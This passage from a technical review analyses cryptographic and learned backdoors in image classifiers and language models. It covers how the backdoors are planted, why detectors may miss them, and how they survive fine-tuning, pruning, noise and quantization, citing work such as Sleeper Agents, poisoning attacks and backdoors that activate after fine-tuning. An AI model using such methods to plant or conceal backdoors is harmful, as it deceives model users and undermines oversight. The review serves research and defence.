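Noise of s = 0.1 lowers the spike ratio by 1 per cent, s = 0.5 lowers it by 20 per cent, and s = 1, where the noise is as large as the weights, halves it. The user would have to reset the threshold long before the noise reached that level, because noise also raises the average output on clean inputs. Noise of 0.05 disables the cosine trigger with a secret of length 10 but lowers the spike ratio by only a quarter of one per cent, because a ReLU responds to the size of the product with the secret rather than to its fractional part, as a cosine does. Weight decay leaves the spike ratio unchanged because it shrinks the weights equally in all directions.

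### What gradients do to a hidden direction

Goldwasser and colleagues left to future work whether both constructions persist under gradient descent. The form of the gradient partly answers this. For a unit that reads the input directly, the gradient with respect to its weight vector is a multiple of the input x. Plain gradient descent therefore changes the vector only by adding multiples of the training inputs, and its dot product with the secret ω changes by the same multiples of x · ω. If every training input is perpendicular to ω, fine-tuning the layer this way does not change the dot product.

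Real inputs are rarely exactly perpendicular to a given direction, so small changes build up. The cosine backdoor fails when these changes reach a few tenths, while the ReLU backdoor fails only if they cancel a large part of the extra variance. Adam weakens the protection for both because it rescales each coordinate separately, which can move the weights in directions in which no training input has a component.

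### Two versions for trained classifiers

Both of these networks have random hidden weights, unlike the image classifiers used in practice. Two papers from May 2026 apply the spiked-variance idea to trained networks.

Choudhary and colleagues start from a finished classifier and change only the fully connected layers at its end. In the final layer, each class has a weight vector, and its score is the product of that vector with the image's features. The attack adds two terms to the vector of class j:

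new vector = old vector + ηⱼ + ξⱼ s

Here s is the secret direction, the same for all classes, and ξⱼ is a random coefficient. The dither ηⱼ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ in every coordinate. Before she changes any weights, the attacker optimises the trigger, a small change to the image, and takes s from the shift it causes in the features. The trigger moves the features a distance β along s, so in the finished model it changes the score of class j by about ξⱼβ. She gives her target class the largest coefficient. If the network has several fully connected layers, the units with the largest positive coefficients in one layer define the secret direction in the next.

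The proof compares the backdoored model with a reference model that has the dither but no spike. It takes a set of random vectors from a sparse PCA problem and adds each one, multiplied by τ, to a different weight vector. If the random vectors have no spike, the result is distributed exactly like the reference model. If they have one, it is distributed like the backdoored model. Any efficient test that separated the two models would therefore solve sparse PCA. The paper extends the argument to several layers by replacing them one at a time.

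Eggen and colleagues take the direction from the network's features. They add a linear layer before the output, train the whole classifier, and then fit a linear boundary between the features of a source class and a target class. The secret key is the direction across this boundary, with only the largest 10 per cent of its entries kept. They multiply the trained layer by a matrix that would add variance θ along the key if the layer's weights were independent and Gaussian. They then merge the layer into the output layer, which restores the original architecture. The trigger is an optimised image change that pushes images of the source class across the boundary.

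Eggen and colleagues conjecture that, for some settings, no practical test could identify the backdoor, even if the defender knows θ and can estimate the key. The sparse PCA proof does not apply here because trained weights are neither Gaussian nor independent, nobody has a formula for their distribution, and the key is not random. The researchers argue that trained weight matrices already contain strong directions, so a test that detects such directions would raise many false alarms. They restrict the conjecture to defenders who cannot train clean models for comparison, and they have no well-defined safe range for θ.

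The two designs also rely on different properties to survive fine-tuning. Choudhary and colleagues try to make the trigger's effect perpendicular to the clean features, so that gradients from clean images don't change the spike. They achieve this only approximately. The average cosine similarity between clean features and the secret direction was 0.11 to 0.18 in their Vision Transformer (ViT) and 0.27 to 0.31 in ResNet-18, so fine-tuning should damage the backdoor more in ResNet-18. Eggen and colleagues use a direction that the classifier needs to separate two classes, so fine-tuning on clean images should tend to preserve it, and removing it could reduce accuracy.

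### The dispute over the clean model

Eggen and colleagues object that the reference model in the proof by Choudhary and colleagues does not occur naturally. Normal training does not end with Gaussian noise on a few weight vectors, so proving that two noisy models look alike does not show that either looks like an ordinary classifier.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the reference has no backdoor because it gives the same answers as a clean model. Small noise does not change the original classifier's answers if its scores are far enough apart. A detector that never flags a clean model must therefore accept the reference, and the proof implies that it will then almost always accept the backdoored model too. In their experiments, the reference and the original agreed on 97.2 to nearly 100 per cent of test images.

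This defence works against a detector that has to be right about every possible clean model. A model repository has an easier task, because it only has to be right about the models people upload. If honest developers rarely add such noise, the repository could reject every model that shows signs of it and seldom reject an honest developer's model. The theorem doesn't rule out a test that recognises the dither. Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial reference, but they have no equivalent theorem for trained networks.

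Their second objection is that the proof assumes ReLUs, while many modern networks use other activation functions. That assumption matters for passing the signal through several layers, but in ResNet-18 and ViT the attack changes only the final layer, which has no activation after it. The undetectability proof concerns only the distribution of the weights.

### Strength against concealment

The sparse PCA proof applies only to weak spikes. With θ as the variance of the coefficients ξ divided by τ², k as the number of nonzero coordinates in the secret, d as the number of features and t as the number of modified weight vectors, θ has to be much smaller than

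k × √(log d / t)

For ResNet-18, d is 512, k is 22 and t is 10, so this hardness scale is about 17. Choudhary and colleagues report values of θ/k between 419 and 1,164 for that network, so θ is between about 9,200 and 25,600. The last column of the table gives √(θ/d), the ratio of the spike's typical length in one weight vector to the dither's.

| Network | θ | Hardness scale | Spike length ÷ dither length |
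|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet (first fully connected layer, t = 39) | 4,100–16,400 | 15 | 1–2 |
| ResNet-18 (t = 10) | 9,200–25,600 | 17 | 4–7 |
| ViT (t = 10) | 6,400–12,500 | 15 | 4–6 |

θ should stay well below the scale, but in every case it is hundreds of times larger. For a dataset with 43 classes, changing all 43 weight vectors would lower the ResNet-18 scale to about 8.

Choudhary and colleagues reply that the condition is asymptotic (it concerns how θ grows as networks get wider) and that θ/k does not rise with width across their three networks. But three networks cannot establish a growth rate, and the theorem gives no protection at a particular size if the spike there is easy to see.

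In ResNet-18, a defender who has the original weights can very easily detect the spike by subtracting them from the suspect model's weights and comparing what remains in the ten weight vectors. The ten remainders would be nearly perpendicular to each other with dither alone, but most would lie almost along the same line with a spike four to seven times as long as the dither. The theorem is supposed to hold even against a defender who knows the original weights, and she will often have them if the attacker started from a public model. If she doesn't have them, the trained weights obscure the spike, but its concealment then depends on those weights rather than on the proof.

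Making θ so large lets a small trigger outweigh the dither. The trigger changes a class's score by roughly √θ × τ × β, while the dither changes it by about τ times the length of the feature vector. If the trigger moves the features by a tenth of their length, its typical effect at θ = 17 is only 0.4 times that of the dither, which the attacker keeps too small to change most answers. At θ = 9,200, it is almost ten times that of the dither. To keep θ within the range the proof covers, the attacker would need a trigger that moves the features much further, which would probably require a more visible change to the image.

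A large θ also makes the backdoor resistant to weight noise. Extra noise of variance s² lowers the ratio from θ to θ/(1 + s²/τ²), as in the random ReLU network, but the trigger still adds ξβ to the target's score. To outweigh this increase, the noise has to change scores by a similar amount, which would usually cause errors on clean images too.

The choice of direction involves a similar compromise, because a random direction is the hardest to guess but the image encoder may barely respond to it. In experiments, Choudhary and colleagues therefore let the trigger optimisation find a direction to which the encoder responds strongly. They argue that a defender cannot predict this direction, because different random starts lead to different directions. But a defender can run the same optimisation many times and test the weights along each direction she finds. Choudhary and colleagues also gave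 the most negative coefficients to the classes most likely to compete with the target. The proof does not cover this matching of coefficients to classes, because its simulated models have independent coefficients.

Three existing detectors did poorly against the attack. Their average advantage, the gap between the rates at which they flagged backdoored and reference models, was 0.12, though UNICORN reached 0.5 in two of the nine settings. All three try to reconstruct a trigger from the model's behaviour, so these results provide little evidence about whether the weights reveal the spike.

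Eggen and colleagues used a θ of 0.1, which is an absolute variance. If the layer's weights have a typical size of 0.03, their variance is about 0.001, so the spike is 100 times larger. In a square matrix of independent random weights, a spike that large would be far outside the range expected by chance. The conjecture therefore depends on how many equally strong directions training creates anyway.

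### A first layer that hides a collision

Bogdanov and colleagues avoid both problems with the reference, because their clean model is a design people already use and their guarantee holds against tests with unlimited computing power. When the key holder adds the secret vector z of +1s and −1s to an input of n coordinates, the m outputs of the frozen first layer are nearly the same as for the original input.

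The attacker first chooses z. For each row of the matrix, she then draws a tiny number and a Gaussian vector whose product with z equals that number. Each row looks Gaussian, but the matrix as a whole is very slightly unusual, because the procedure is more likely to produce matrices that have more vectors like z, in proportion to how many they have. The main step of the proof shows that the number of such vectors is nearly the same for almost all matrices when m is much smaller than n. The best possible test therefore has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor, and Bogdanov and colleagues found an efficient test that comes close to it.

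In this construction, the backdoor becomes both stronger and harder to detect as n/m grows. For n = 1,000 and m = 50, an ordinary vector of +1s and −1s changes each output by about 32, while the secret vector changes it by about 32/2²⁰, or 0.00003, ignoring constant factors. The bound on detection is weak at this size because √(m/n) is 0.22. The layer would need 10,000 inputs for every output to reduce that value to 0.01.

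The theorem does not cover changes to the first layer, but the effect of noise there is easy to calculate. Noise with standard deviation σ adds a random error of about σ√n to each output change. This error exceeds the original change when σ is larger than 2^(−n/m), which is about one in a million here.

| Noise on the first layer, σ | Typical output change from the secret |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00003 |
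| 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 0.03 | 1 |

The key still gives its holder an advantage after the first of these errors. Under standard lattice assumptions, outsiders cannot find a vector that changes every output by much less than 1, and finding one is just as hard with the noisy matrix because it is still nearly Gaussian. The key holder's advantage shrinks from a factor of tens of thousands to almost nothing as σ approaches 1/√n, or 0.03 in this example.

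Storing the matrix in bfloat16 causes errors of about 0.0017 per weight. That is enough to make the secret change each output by about 0.05, more than a thousand times as much as before rounding. In FP32 the rounding errors are too small to matter. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a model's owner could also use the secret to prove ownership by showing that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros. An owner who expects others to round the first layer would have to accept a much larger difference as proof.

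## Experiments on cryptographic backdoors after weight changes

Nearly all the measurements of how weight changes affect cryptographic backdoors come from two papers published in May 2026, both of which tested hidden-direction backdoors in image classifiers. Most of the backdoors survived, but the raw success rates overstate how well, because the same triggers often fool clean models. Two other projects built working signature checks but did not test them after changing any weights.

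### Fine-tuning the last layers

Choudhary and colleagues tested a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer (ViT). They trained each on CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of animals and vehicles), SVHN (digits from house numbers) and GTSRB (43 types of traffic sign). After planting the backdoor, they fine-tuned each model for 20 passes over about 500 clean images for CIFAR-10, 730 for SVHN and 390 for GTSRB. Fine-tuning updated only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, which contain the backdoor.

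The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over ten runs. The "clean model" column shows how often the same trigger worked on the original model, which had no backdoor and had not been fine-tuned.

| Dataset | Network | Clean model | Backdoored model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 0.3 | 99.5 | Over 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1.8 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
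| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 18.6 | 99.6 | Over 99 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 28.6 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.9 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| SVHN | ViT | 0.4 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 11.6 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 2.8 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 1.2 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

In seven of the nine cases, the trigger still worked much more often after fine-tuning than on the clean model. In the other two, fine-tuning removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect. The trigger's success rate ended 2 points above the clean model's for ResNet-18 on SVHN and below it for ConvNet on GTSRB.

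ViT lost less attack success than ResNet-18 on every dataset. This fits the earlier finding that the secret direction is closer to perpendicular to clean features in ViT. But ViT also classified at least 95 per cent of clean images correctly before fine-tuning, so its training loss was probably low and its gradients small, which could also explain the difference. Neither explanation accounts for the ConvNet results. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor survived almost intact even though fine-tuning clearly changed how ConvNet handled clean images, raising its accuracy from 74.1 to 79.1 per cent in the first pass. On GTSRB, ConvNet lost 70 points of attack success.

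Planting the backdoor lowered ConvNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6 points, and a single pass of fine-tuning recovered most of that loss. The trigger still worked more than 99 per cent of the time after fine-tuning, so a user who saw the accuracy improve might wrongly conclude that she had repaired the model.

Success rates also varied widely between runs. On GTSRB, the rates before fine-tuning had standard deviations of 24 to 29 points. Choudhary and colleagues point out that an attacker can measure how strongly each candidate direction responds to a trigger before planting a backdoor, and discard the weak ones, so a careful attacker would probably start with a higher success rate than these averages. The clean model's response to the trigger varied too. For ViT on CIFAR-10, it averaged 18.6 per cent with a standard deviation of 35.5 points, which would fit a trigger that fooled the clean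 model about 90 per cent of the time in two of the runs and almost never in the rest.

This fine-tuning was mild. With batches of 128 images, a common size, 20 passes over 500 images amount to only 80 updates. Users who adapt a model to a new task often have far more data and also train the feature encoder, which can break the trigger even if the planted weights stay intact. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is unreliable as the only defence. Their results support this for a defender who has a few hundred images and trains only the last layers, but they don't show whether the backdoor would survive heavier training.

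### Pruning, clipping and noise

Eggen and colleagues tested a wider range of edits on ResNet18 and ViT, using CIFAR-10 and three medical datasets: BloodMNIST (blood cells), DermaMNIST (skin lesions) and PathMNIST (tissue samples). Each backdoor made the model mistake one class for another, with the pair chosen at random. They repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

They pruned the weights, clipped them or added noise to them, up to the 5 per cent accuracy limit described earlier. For clipping, they tried cut-offs between 10 and 100 per cent of the model's largest weight. For noise, they tried standard deviations from 0.001 to 5 and averaged the results of five draws.

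The table gives attack success rates in per cent. As before, the clean model had not gone through the edits.

| Network | True class → attacker's class | Clean model | Backdoored model | Pruned | Clipped | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Basophil → eosinophil | 19 | 96 | 100 | 73 | 89 |
| ResNet18 | Erythroblast → basophil | 49 | 90 | 66 | 54 | 55 |
| ResNet18 | Deer → horse | 64 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 86 |
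| ResNet18 | Ship → truck | 33 | 93 | 93 | 92 | 85 |
| ResNet18 | Mole → vascular lesion | 89 | 95 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| ResNet18 | Melanoma → dermatofibroma | 57 | 98 | 94 | 97 | 96 |
| ResNet18 | Background → debris | 53 | 85 | 74 | 75 | 79 |
| ResNet18 | Lymphocytes → debris | 27 | 88 | 99 | 35 | 68 |
| ViT | Basophil → eosinophil | 0 | 89 | 75 | 92 | 93 |
| ViT | Lymphocyte → monocyte | 25 | 98 | 44 | 78 | 71 |
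| ViT | Car → truck | 91 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| ViT | Truck → car | 80 | 90 | 89 | 83 | 84 |
| ViT | Basal cell carcinoma → melanoma | 88 | 99 | 99 | 81 | 74 |
| ViT | Melanoma → dermatofibroma | 52 | 97 | 99 | 84 | 88 |
| ViT | Fat → background | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ViT | Lymphocytes → debris | 28 | 87 | 96 | 87 | 79 |

Eggen and colleagues also fine-tuned the models for five passes, with and without pruning them first. They plotted these results as curves without tabulating them, but they describe the success rate as high after every defence.

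### How much of the success comes from the backdoor

In five of the 16 cases, the trigger worked on the clean model at least 80 per cent of the time. For example, ViT misclassified triggered images of fat as background 100 per cent of the time after every edit, but the clean model did so 96 per cent of the time. These triggers are mostly ordinary adversarial examples, meaning inputs that exploit weaknesses the model already had.

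In the other 11 cases, which are more informative, the backdoor raised the success rate by an average of 55 points over the clean model. This advantage fell to 48 points after pruning, 44 after noise and 41 after clipping, so the edits removed between an eighth and a quarter of it. The basophil backdoor in ViT survived most clearly. Its trigger never worked on the clean model, but it worked on the backdoored model at least 75 per cent of the time after each edit.

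Eggen and colleagues claim that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. Their results contradict this for two ResNet18 models, where clipping removed most of the backdoor's effect and left the model usable. Clipping cut the success rate of the erythroblast backdoor from 90 to 54 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for the clean model, and the uncertainty ranges of the 54 and 49 per cent figures overlap. The model's overall accuracy fell only from 97 to 96 per cent. For the lymphocyte backdoor, clipping cut the success rate from 88 to 35 per cent, close to the clean model's 27 per cent, while accuracy fell from 87 to 84 per cent.

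The claim is better supported if "neutralise" means making the trigger fail. After clipping, the erythroblast trigger still produced the answer the attacker wanted more than half the time. But she could have achieved almost the same rate on a clean model, so removing the backdoor could not prevent this.

The table also shows no single edit that a defender could rely on without knowing which backdoor the network contains. Clipping nearly removed the lymphocyte backdoor in ResNet18 but hardly affected the ship backdoor in the same kind of network. Pruning was the most effective edit against the lymphocyte backdoor in the ViT trained on blood cells, but it raised the success rate of both backdoors that made the network classify lymphocytes as debris.

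The unedited clean model may also be a misleading baseline. After pruning, the lymphocyte trigger's success in ResNet18 rose from 88 to 99 per cent. Pruning may have made this model more likely to predict "debris". If it might have done the same to a clean model, the 27 per cent baseline may be too low. When Choudhary and colleagues added their Gaussian dither to clean models, the trigger's success changed by less than 1 percentage point, so at least some edits hardly change the baseline. But they had calibrated the dither to leave the models' predictions unchanged, whereas the edits in the other study were strong enough to reduce accuracy.

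The accuracy limit was also looser in practice than 5 per cent, since pruning reduced ResNet18's accuracy on skin lesions from 73 to 62 per cent in the melanoma case. The noise results do not include the standard deviation at which each model reached the limit, so readers cannot compare them directly with the calculated tolerances of other backdoors.

### Why the hidden direction can absorb damage

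Eggen and colleagues varied the strength of the planted spike, θ, in the ResNet18 model that misclassifies basophils as eosinophils. Their main experiments used θ = 0.1.

| Spike strength θ | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24% | 98% |
| 0.025 | 88% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 94% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 97% |
| 0.5 | Almost 100% | 92% |
| 1 | 100% | 81% |

With the spike at a quarter of its standard strength, the trigger still worked 88 per cent of the time. At a tenth, it worked 24 per cent of the time, barely more than the clean model's 19 per cent. An edit that only weakened the spike would therefore have to remove most of it before the success rate dropped sharply. These results are only a rough guide to the effect of an edit, because an edit also changes the rest of the network, and the attacker may have no chance to adjust her trigger afterwards.

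An attacker who expects some damage to the backdoor can also compensate with a stronger trigger, which changes the image more visibly. In the same model, relaxing the penalty that keeps the trigger faint raised the success rate from 96 per cent to 100 per cent, while doubling the penalty lowered it to 35 per cent. A stronger trigger would probably fool clean models more often too, so part of the extra success would not come from the backdoor.

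Eggen and colleagues suggest that the persistence guarantees of Goldwasser and colleagues approximately hold for these models. That connection is weak because the guarantees require a zero gradient. The planted weights in this design help classify ordinary images, so they generally receive nonzero gradients during fine-tuning. Their other explanation, that the backdoor lies along a direction the classifier needs, is more plausible.

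### Signature checks outside the network

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* tested its signature backdoor on ResNet-18. A separate program extracts a message and its signature from the image's pixels and, if the signature is valid, changes the network's scores so that a wrong class ranks first.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* reports no test in which anyone changed the network's weights. In the tests it does report, valid signatures reduced accuracy from 92.29 to 0.80 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 80.11 to 1.03 per cent on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. The model behaved normally when the researchers put the message and signature in the wrong pixels.

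The backdoor would predictably survive such a test, because editing ResNet-18's weights would not change the separate program. But a user who downloaded only the weights and ran them with her own code would not receive the backdoor. The program can also be slow. With the post-quantum signature scheme Dilithium2, extracting the hidden data took up to 25.8 times as long as running ResNet-18.

The master's thesis *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models* (van Harskamp, 2025) describes two signature backdoors for TinyBERT, a small language model that judges whether two sentences have the same meaning. In one, ordinary code checks an RSA signature at the end of the input text. If the signature is valid, the last character of the message determines the model's answer. As with the image backdoor, editing TinyBERT's weights would not affect the check.

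### A check made to look like a network

The thesis's other signature backdoor comes closer to a verification circuit. Van Harskamp built both the hash function and the signature check from the operations of PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, so that they would look more like part of the model. The signature scheme, Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar, checks whether a 96-byte signature satisfies 32 quadratic equations whose coefficients form the public key. The arithmetic works on bytes under special rules, so the check multiplies with a lookup table of 65,536 entries and adds with a loop of XORs, neither of which is an ordinary layer of weights.

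The hash has layers of weights, but it is extremely sensitive to errors. It represents data as numbers between 0 and 1 and passes them through three layers. After each layer, it applies a zigzag function at least 50 times. Each segment of this function has a steepness of either 1/q or 1/(0.5 − q), where q is a secret parameter between 0 and 0.5. Both are greater than 2, so each application more than doubles a small error.

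Rounding a number in this range to 32 bits can change it by about one part in 30 million. After 25 doublings, that error is as large as the range from 0 to 1. Rounding the hash weights from 64 to 32 bits would therefore almost certainly change the hash and make the check reject every valid signature. Even the last digit of a 64-bit number matters, because the three layers apply the function at least 150 times in total, so the attacker's signing software would have to add numbers in the same order as the model. The threshold circuits discussed earlier would tolerate errors this small.

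Van Harskamp did not test whether the backdoor survives weight changes. The benchmarks measured only running time, which rose from 0.49 seconds for plain TinyBERT to 3.24 seconds with the disguised check. The hash took 2.22 seconds.

The thesis also includes small versions of the two white-box undetectable backdoors by Goldwasser and colleagues. Both networks classified points as inside or outside a circle. In the cosine network, the trigger reduced accuracy from 99.31 to 6.62 per cent, while random changes to the input reduced it only to 50.19 per cent, so the secret direction clearly mattered. The ReLU network started with an accuracy of only 52.83 per cent. The trigger lowered this to 45.30 per cent, but random changes lowered it further, to 43.38 per cent. The key gave no measurable advantage, so this network could not have been used to test whether the backdoor persists. Van Harskamp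 did not add noise to the weights of either network.

### A frozen layer with a very small collision

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small demonstration of their backdoor using Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing. They planted the secret in a frozen first layer that reduced 784 pixel values to 256 numbers, then trained the later layers. A simple classifier that used the network's output reached about 89 per cent accuracy. The backdoor was in place throughout this training, but the first layer was frozen, so the demonstration did not test whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning of that layer.

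They also tested how well algorithms without the key could find vectors that barely change the output of single layers with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. The secret vector changed the output by only 1.6 to 3.3 parts in 10 billion. The best of these algorithms for each layer size found vectors that changed it by 0.03 to 0.13, hundreds of millions of times as much.

The earlier noise calculation also applies to these layers, although Bogdanov and colleagues did not edit them. Storing a layer in 32 bits would make the secret vector change the output several hundred times more than before, but still far less than the best vector an outsider could find. In the layer with ten outputs, random noise of about 1 per cent of a typical weight would remove the key's advantage over the best competing algorithm.

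### Combinations without published data

Draguns and colleagues compiled cryptographic functions directly into transformer weights in 2024, as Eggen and colleagues note. The table covers the other designs and shows which weight changes have published measurements as of December 2026.

| Backdoor | Fine-tuning | Pruning or clipping | Weight noise | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse spike (Choudhary and colleagues) | Last layers only | No data found | No data found | No data found |
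| Direction between classes (Eggen and colleagues) | Five passes, shown as curves | 16 cases | 16 cases | No data found |
| Random cosine or ReLU features (van Harskamp) | No data found | No data found | No data found | No data found |
| Frozen first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Later layers only | No data found | No data found | No data found |
| Signature check in separate code | No data found | No data found | No data found | No data found |
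| Signature check in PyTorch operations (van Harskamp) | No data found | No data found | No data found | No data found |
| Compiled hash circuit (Domunco and colleagues) | No data found | No data found | No data found | No data found |

The table omits the obfuscated network from *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* because there is no practical version to test.

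The most conspicuous gap in the data is quantization, which takes little time to test. There are also no data on low-rank adapters or on fine-tuning for a different task, and the only sequence of edits tested is pruning followed by fine-tuning. All the results are for image classifiers, although the quantized models that users download most often are language models.

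## How other kinds of backdoor survive the same changes

Researchers have tested ordinary backdoors against weight changes far more often than cryptographic ones, and in language models as well as image classifiers. Most ordinary backdoors still work when their internal signals are slightly wrong, but a signature check does not. Results on ordinary backdoors therefore apply to a verification circuit only when the backdoors survive for a reason other than this tolerance.

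### Backdoors set by hand in the weights

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin wrote backdoors directly into the weights of trained image classifiers. They pointed out that single neurons can act as AND, OR and NOT gates, so in principle an attacker could build any logic from them. The backdoors they tested were much simpler than a hash circuit. They chose units that the classifier hardly needed, strengthened the incoming weights until triggered and clean images produced clearly different signals, and used these units to raise the score of the attacker's class.

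To protect the backdoor from fine-tuning, Hong and colleagues lowered the bias of each chosen unit so that its output stayed near zero on clean images. A unit that outputs zero blocks gradients, as in a signature verifier, but the protection here is only approximate because they set the cut-off roughly one to three standard deviations above the average clean signal. If the signals follow a normal distribution, 16 per cent of clean images still activate the unit and send gradients into it at one standard deviation, and 0.1 per cent do at three.

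The table compares these backdoors with ones learned from poisoned training data. It gives the range of attack success rates, in per cent, across networks, datasets and triggers. For the last three rows, the researchers increased the damage until the model lost 5 per cent of its accuracy.

| Change | Handcrafted | Learned from poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96–100 | 93–100 |
| Fine-tuning, five passes | 88–100 | 82–100 |
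| Pruning inactive filters | 81–96 | 69–98 |
| Weight noise | 98–100 | Not reported |
| Clipping | 86–100 | Not reported |

The fine-tuning result depends on the data. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned each model on more images from its original dataset. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues instead fine-tuned a German traffic sign classifier on Belgian signs. The handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one pass through the data, while a backdoor learned from poisoned data faded slowly.

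Their copy of the handcrafted attack may have been weaker from the start. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, its trigger lowered accuracy to 19.6 per cent, while the poisoned backdoor's trigger lowered it to 10.1 per cent, about chance level. The change of dataset could also explain the result, because a bias that keeps a unit inactive on German signs may not do so on Belgian ones.

A signature verifier does not have this second weakness, because no ordinary dataset contains valid signatures. The lack of a gradient therefore protects a verifier more reliably than it protects a handcrafted backdoor, except in the cases described earlier, such as weight decay and smooth activations.

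We can infer little about a verifier from the noise result. The smallest noise Hong and colleagues tried had a standard deviation of 0.01. By the earlier calculation, a full-size Keccak circuit with weights of 1 almost always fails at 0.0015 if noise is also added to its zero weights. A single wrong gate can make a hash incorrect, while a handcrafted unit only has to separate two groups of signals that are far apart.

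### Learned backdoors in language models

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) studied language models with hidden triggers. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), some of the planted behaviours survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training could even make the model better at recognising its trigger.

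Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, though they made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. The poisoned documents were spread over the whole training run, so the experiment measured how easily a backdoor forms, not how long it lasts.

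Souly and colleagues tested persistence separately in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pre-training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate started near 100 per cent and slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the training data. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but worked more often after 3,000 steps, so researchers can misjudge which backdoor will last if they test only briefly.

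Fine-tuning on the backdoor's own task can remove it much faster. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* planted backdoors in three small models while training them to judge film reviews, and compared triggers made of rare words with triggers optimised to persist. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Rare words, at release | Rare words, after clean reviews | Optimised, after clean reviews | Optimised, after code and mathematics too |
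|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100 | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 87 | 4 | 100 | 100 |

The optimised trigger makes learning the backdoor and learning the clean task pull the model in similar directions. Let g_c be the gradient of the loss on clean data, and g_b the gradient of the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger works. One step of size η on clean data moves the weights by −ηg_c, so the backdoor's loss changes by approximately

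−η (g_b · g_c)

A step of clean training strengthens the backdoor if the dot product is positive, weakens it if the dot product is negative, and has almost no effect on it if the dot product is zero.

The cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.60 for the optimised trigger and 0.20 for rare words. According to the formula, even 0.20 should protect the backdoor, yet the success rate fell from 100 to 70 per cent. One possible reason is that the similarity was measured at the outputs of the last layer, not over all the weights. The gradients also change during training. A high similarity at release is therefore useful evidence that a backdoor will persist, but it does not guarantee it.

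How well these backdoors survive also depends on the fine-tuning data. The last column of the table comes from runs that mixed some film reviews into the code and mathematics. Without the reviews, the optimised backdoor in Qwen2.5-1.5B worked only 67 per cent of the time, and the model's accuracy on reviews was 81 per cent instead of 88. The backdoor shared features with the review task, and both weakened when the user stopped training on that task.

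A backdoor can also survive because it has little in common with the user's data. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor instruction that makes a model reveal the data a user later fine-tunes it on. The extracted text matched the real data better as fine-tuning increased from one pass to ten. The paper attributes this robustness to how much the backdoor instruction differs from ordinary ones, which would keep the dot product near zero. But a model also memorises more with every pass, so the better matches do not prove that the backdoor stayed equally strong.

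A verification circuit can survive only in this second way. Clean data produces no gradient inside a silent verifier, so an attacker has no gradient there to align the backdoor's with. Overlap with the user's task could help preserve the layers that prepare the circuit's input, because the user's training would keep their features useful. But those features can still shift enough to flip a bit in a hash while remaining useful for judging reviews.

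### Backdoors that activate after fine-tuning

Some attackers use the victim's fine-tuning to switch the backdoor on. *Hibernated Backdoor* repeats three steps: training the classifier on clean images, strengthening the statistical link between the gradients for clean and triggered images, and then training on triggered images with their correct labels to suppress the backdoor. In the digit classifier described earlier, fine-tuning on 100 clean images was enough to activate the backdoor.

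*Watch your steps* simulates the user's fine-tuning during the attack. After each simulated run of 50 steps, the attacker adjusts the starting weights so that the harmful behaviour appears after fine-tuning but not before. The attacker also adds random noise to the weights during the simulation to make the attack less dependent on the particular data. Fine-tuning is the trigger, so the attack needs no special input.

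In one test, the attack planted a tendency to insert advertisements in Phi-2, a small language model. Before fine-tuning, 0.3 per cent of the model's answers contained one. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, the rate was 65 per cent with mathematics data, 47 per cent with programming data and 0.6 per cent with AlpacaGPT4, a set of general instructions. Another version of the attack weakened the safety training of Llama-3.2-3B. After fine-tuning, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 3 per cent to between 56 and 95 per cent, depending on the data. The same fine-tuning raised the rate to between 11 and 43 per cent in the unattacked model, so the attack did not cause the whole increase.

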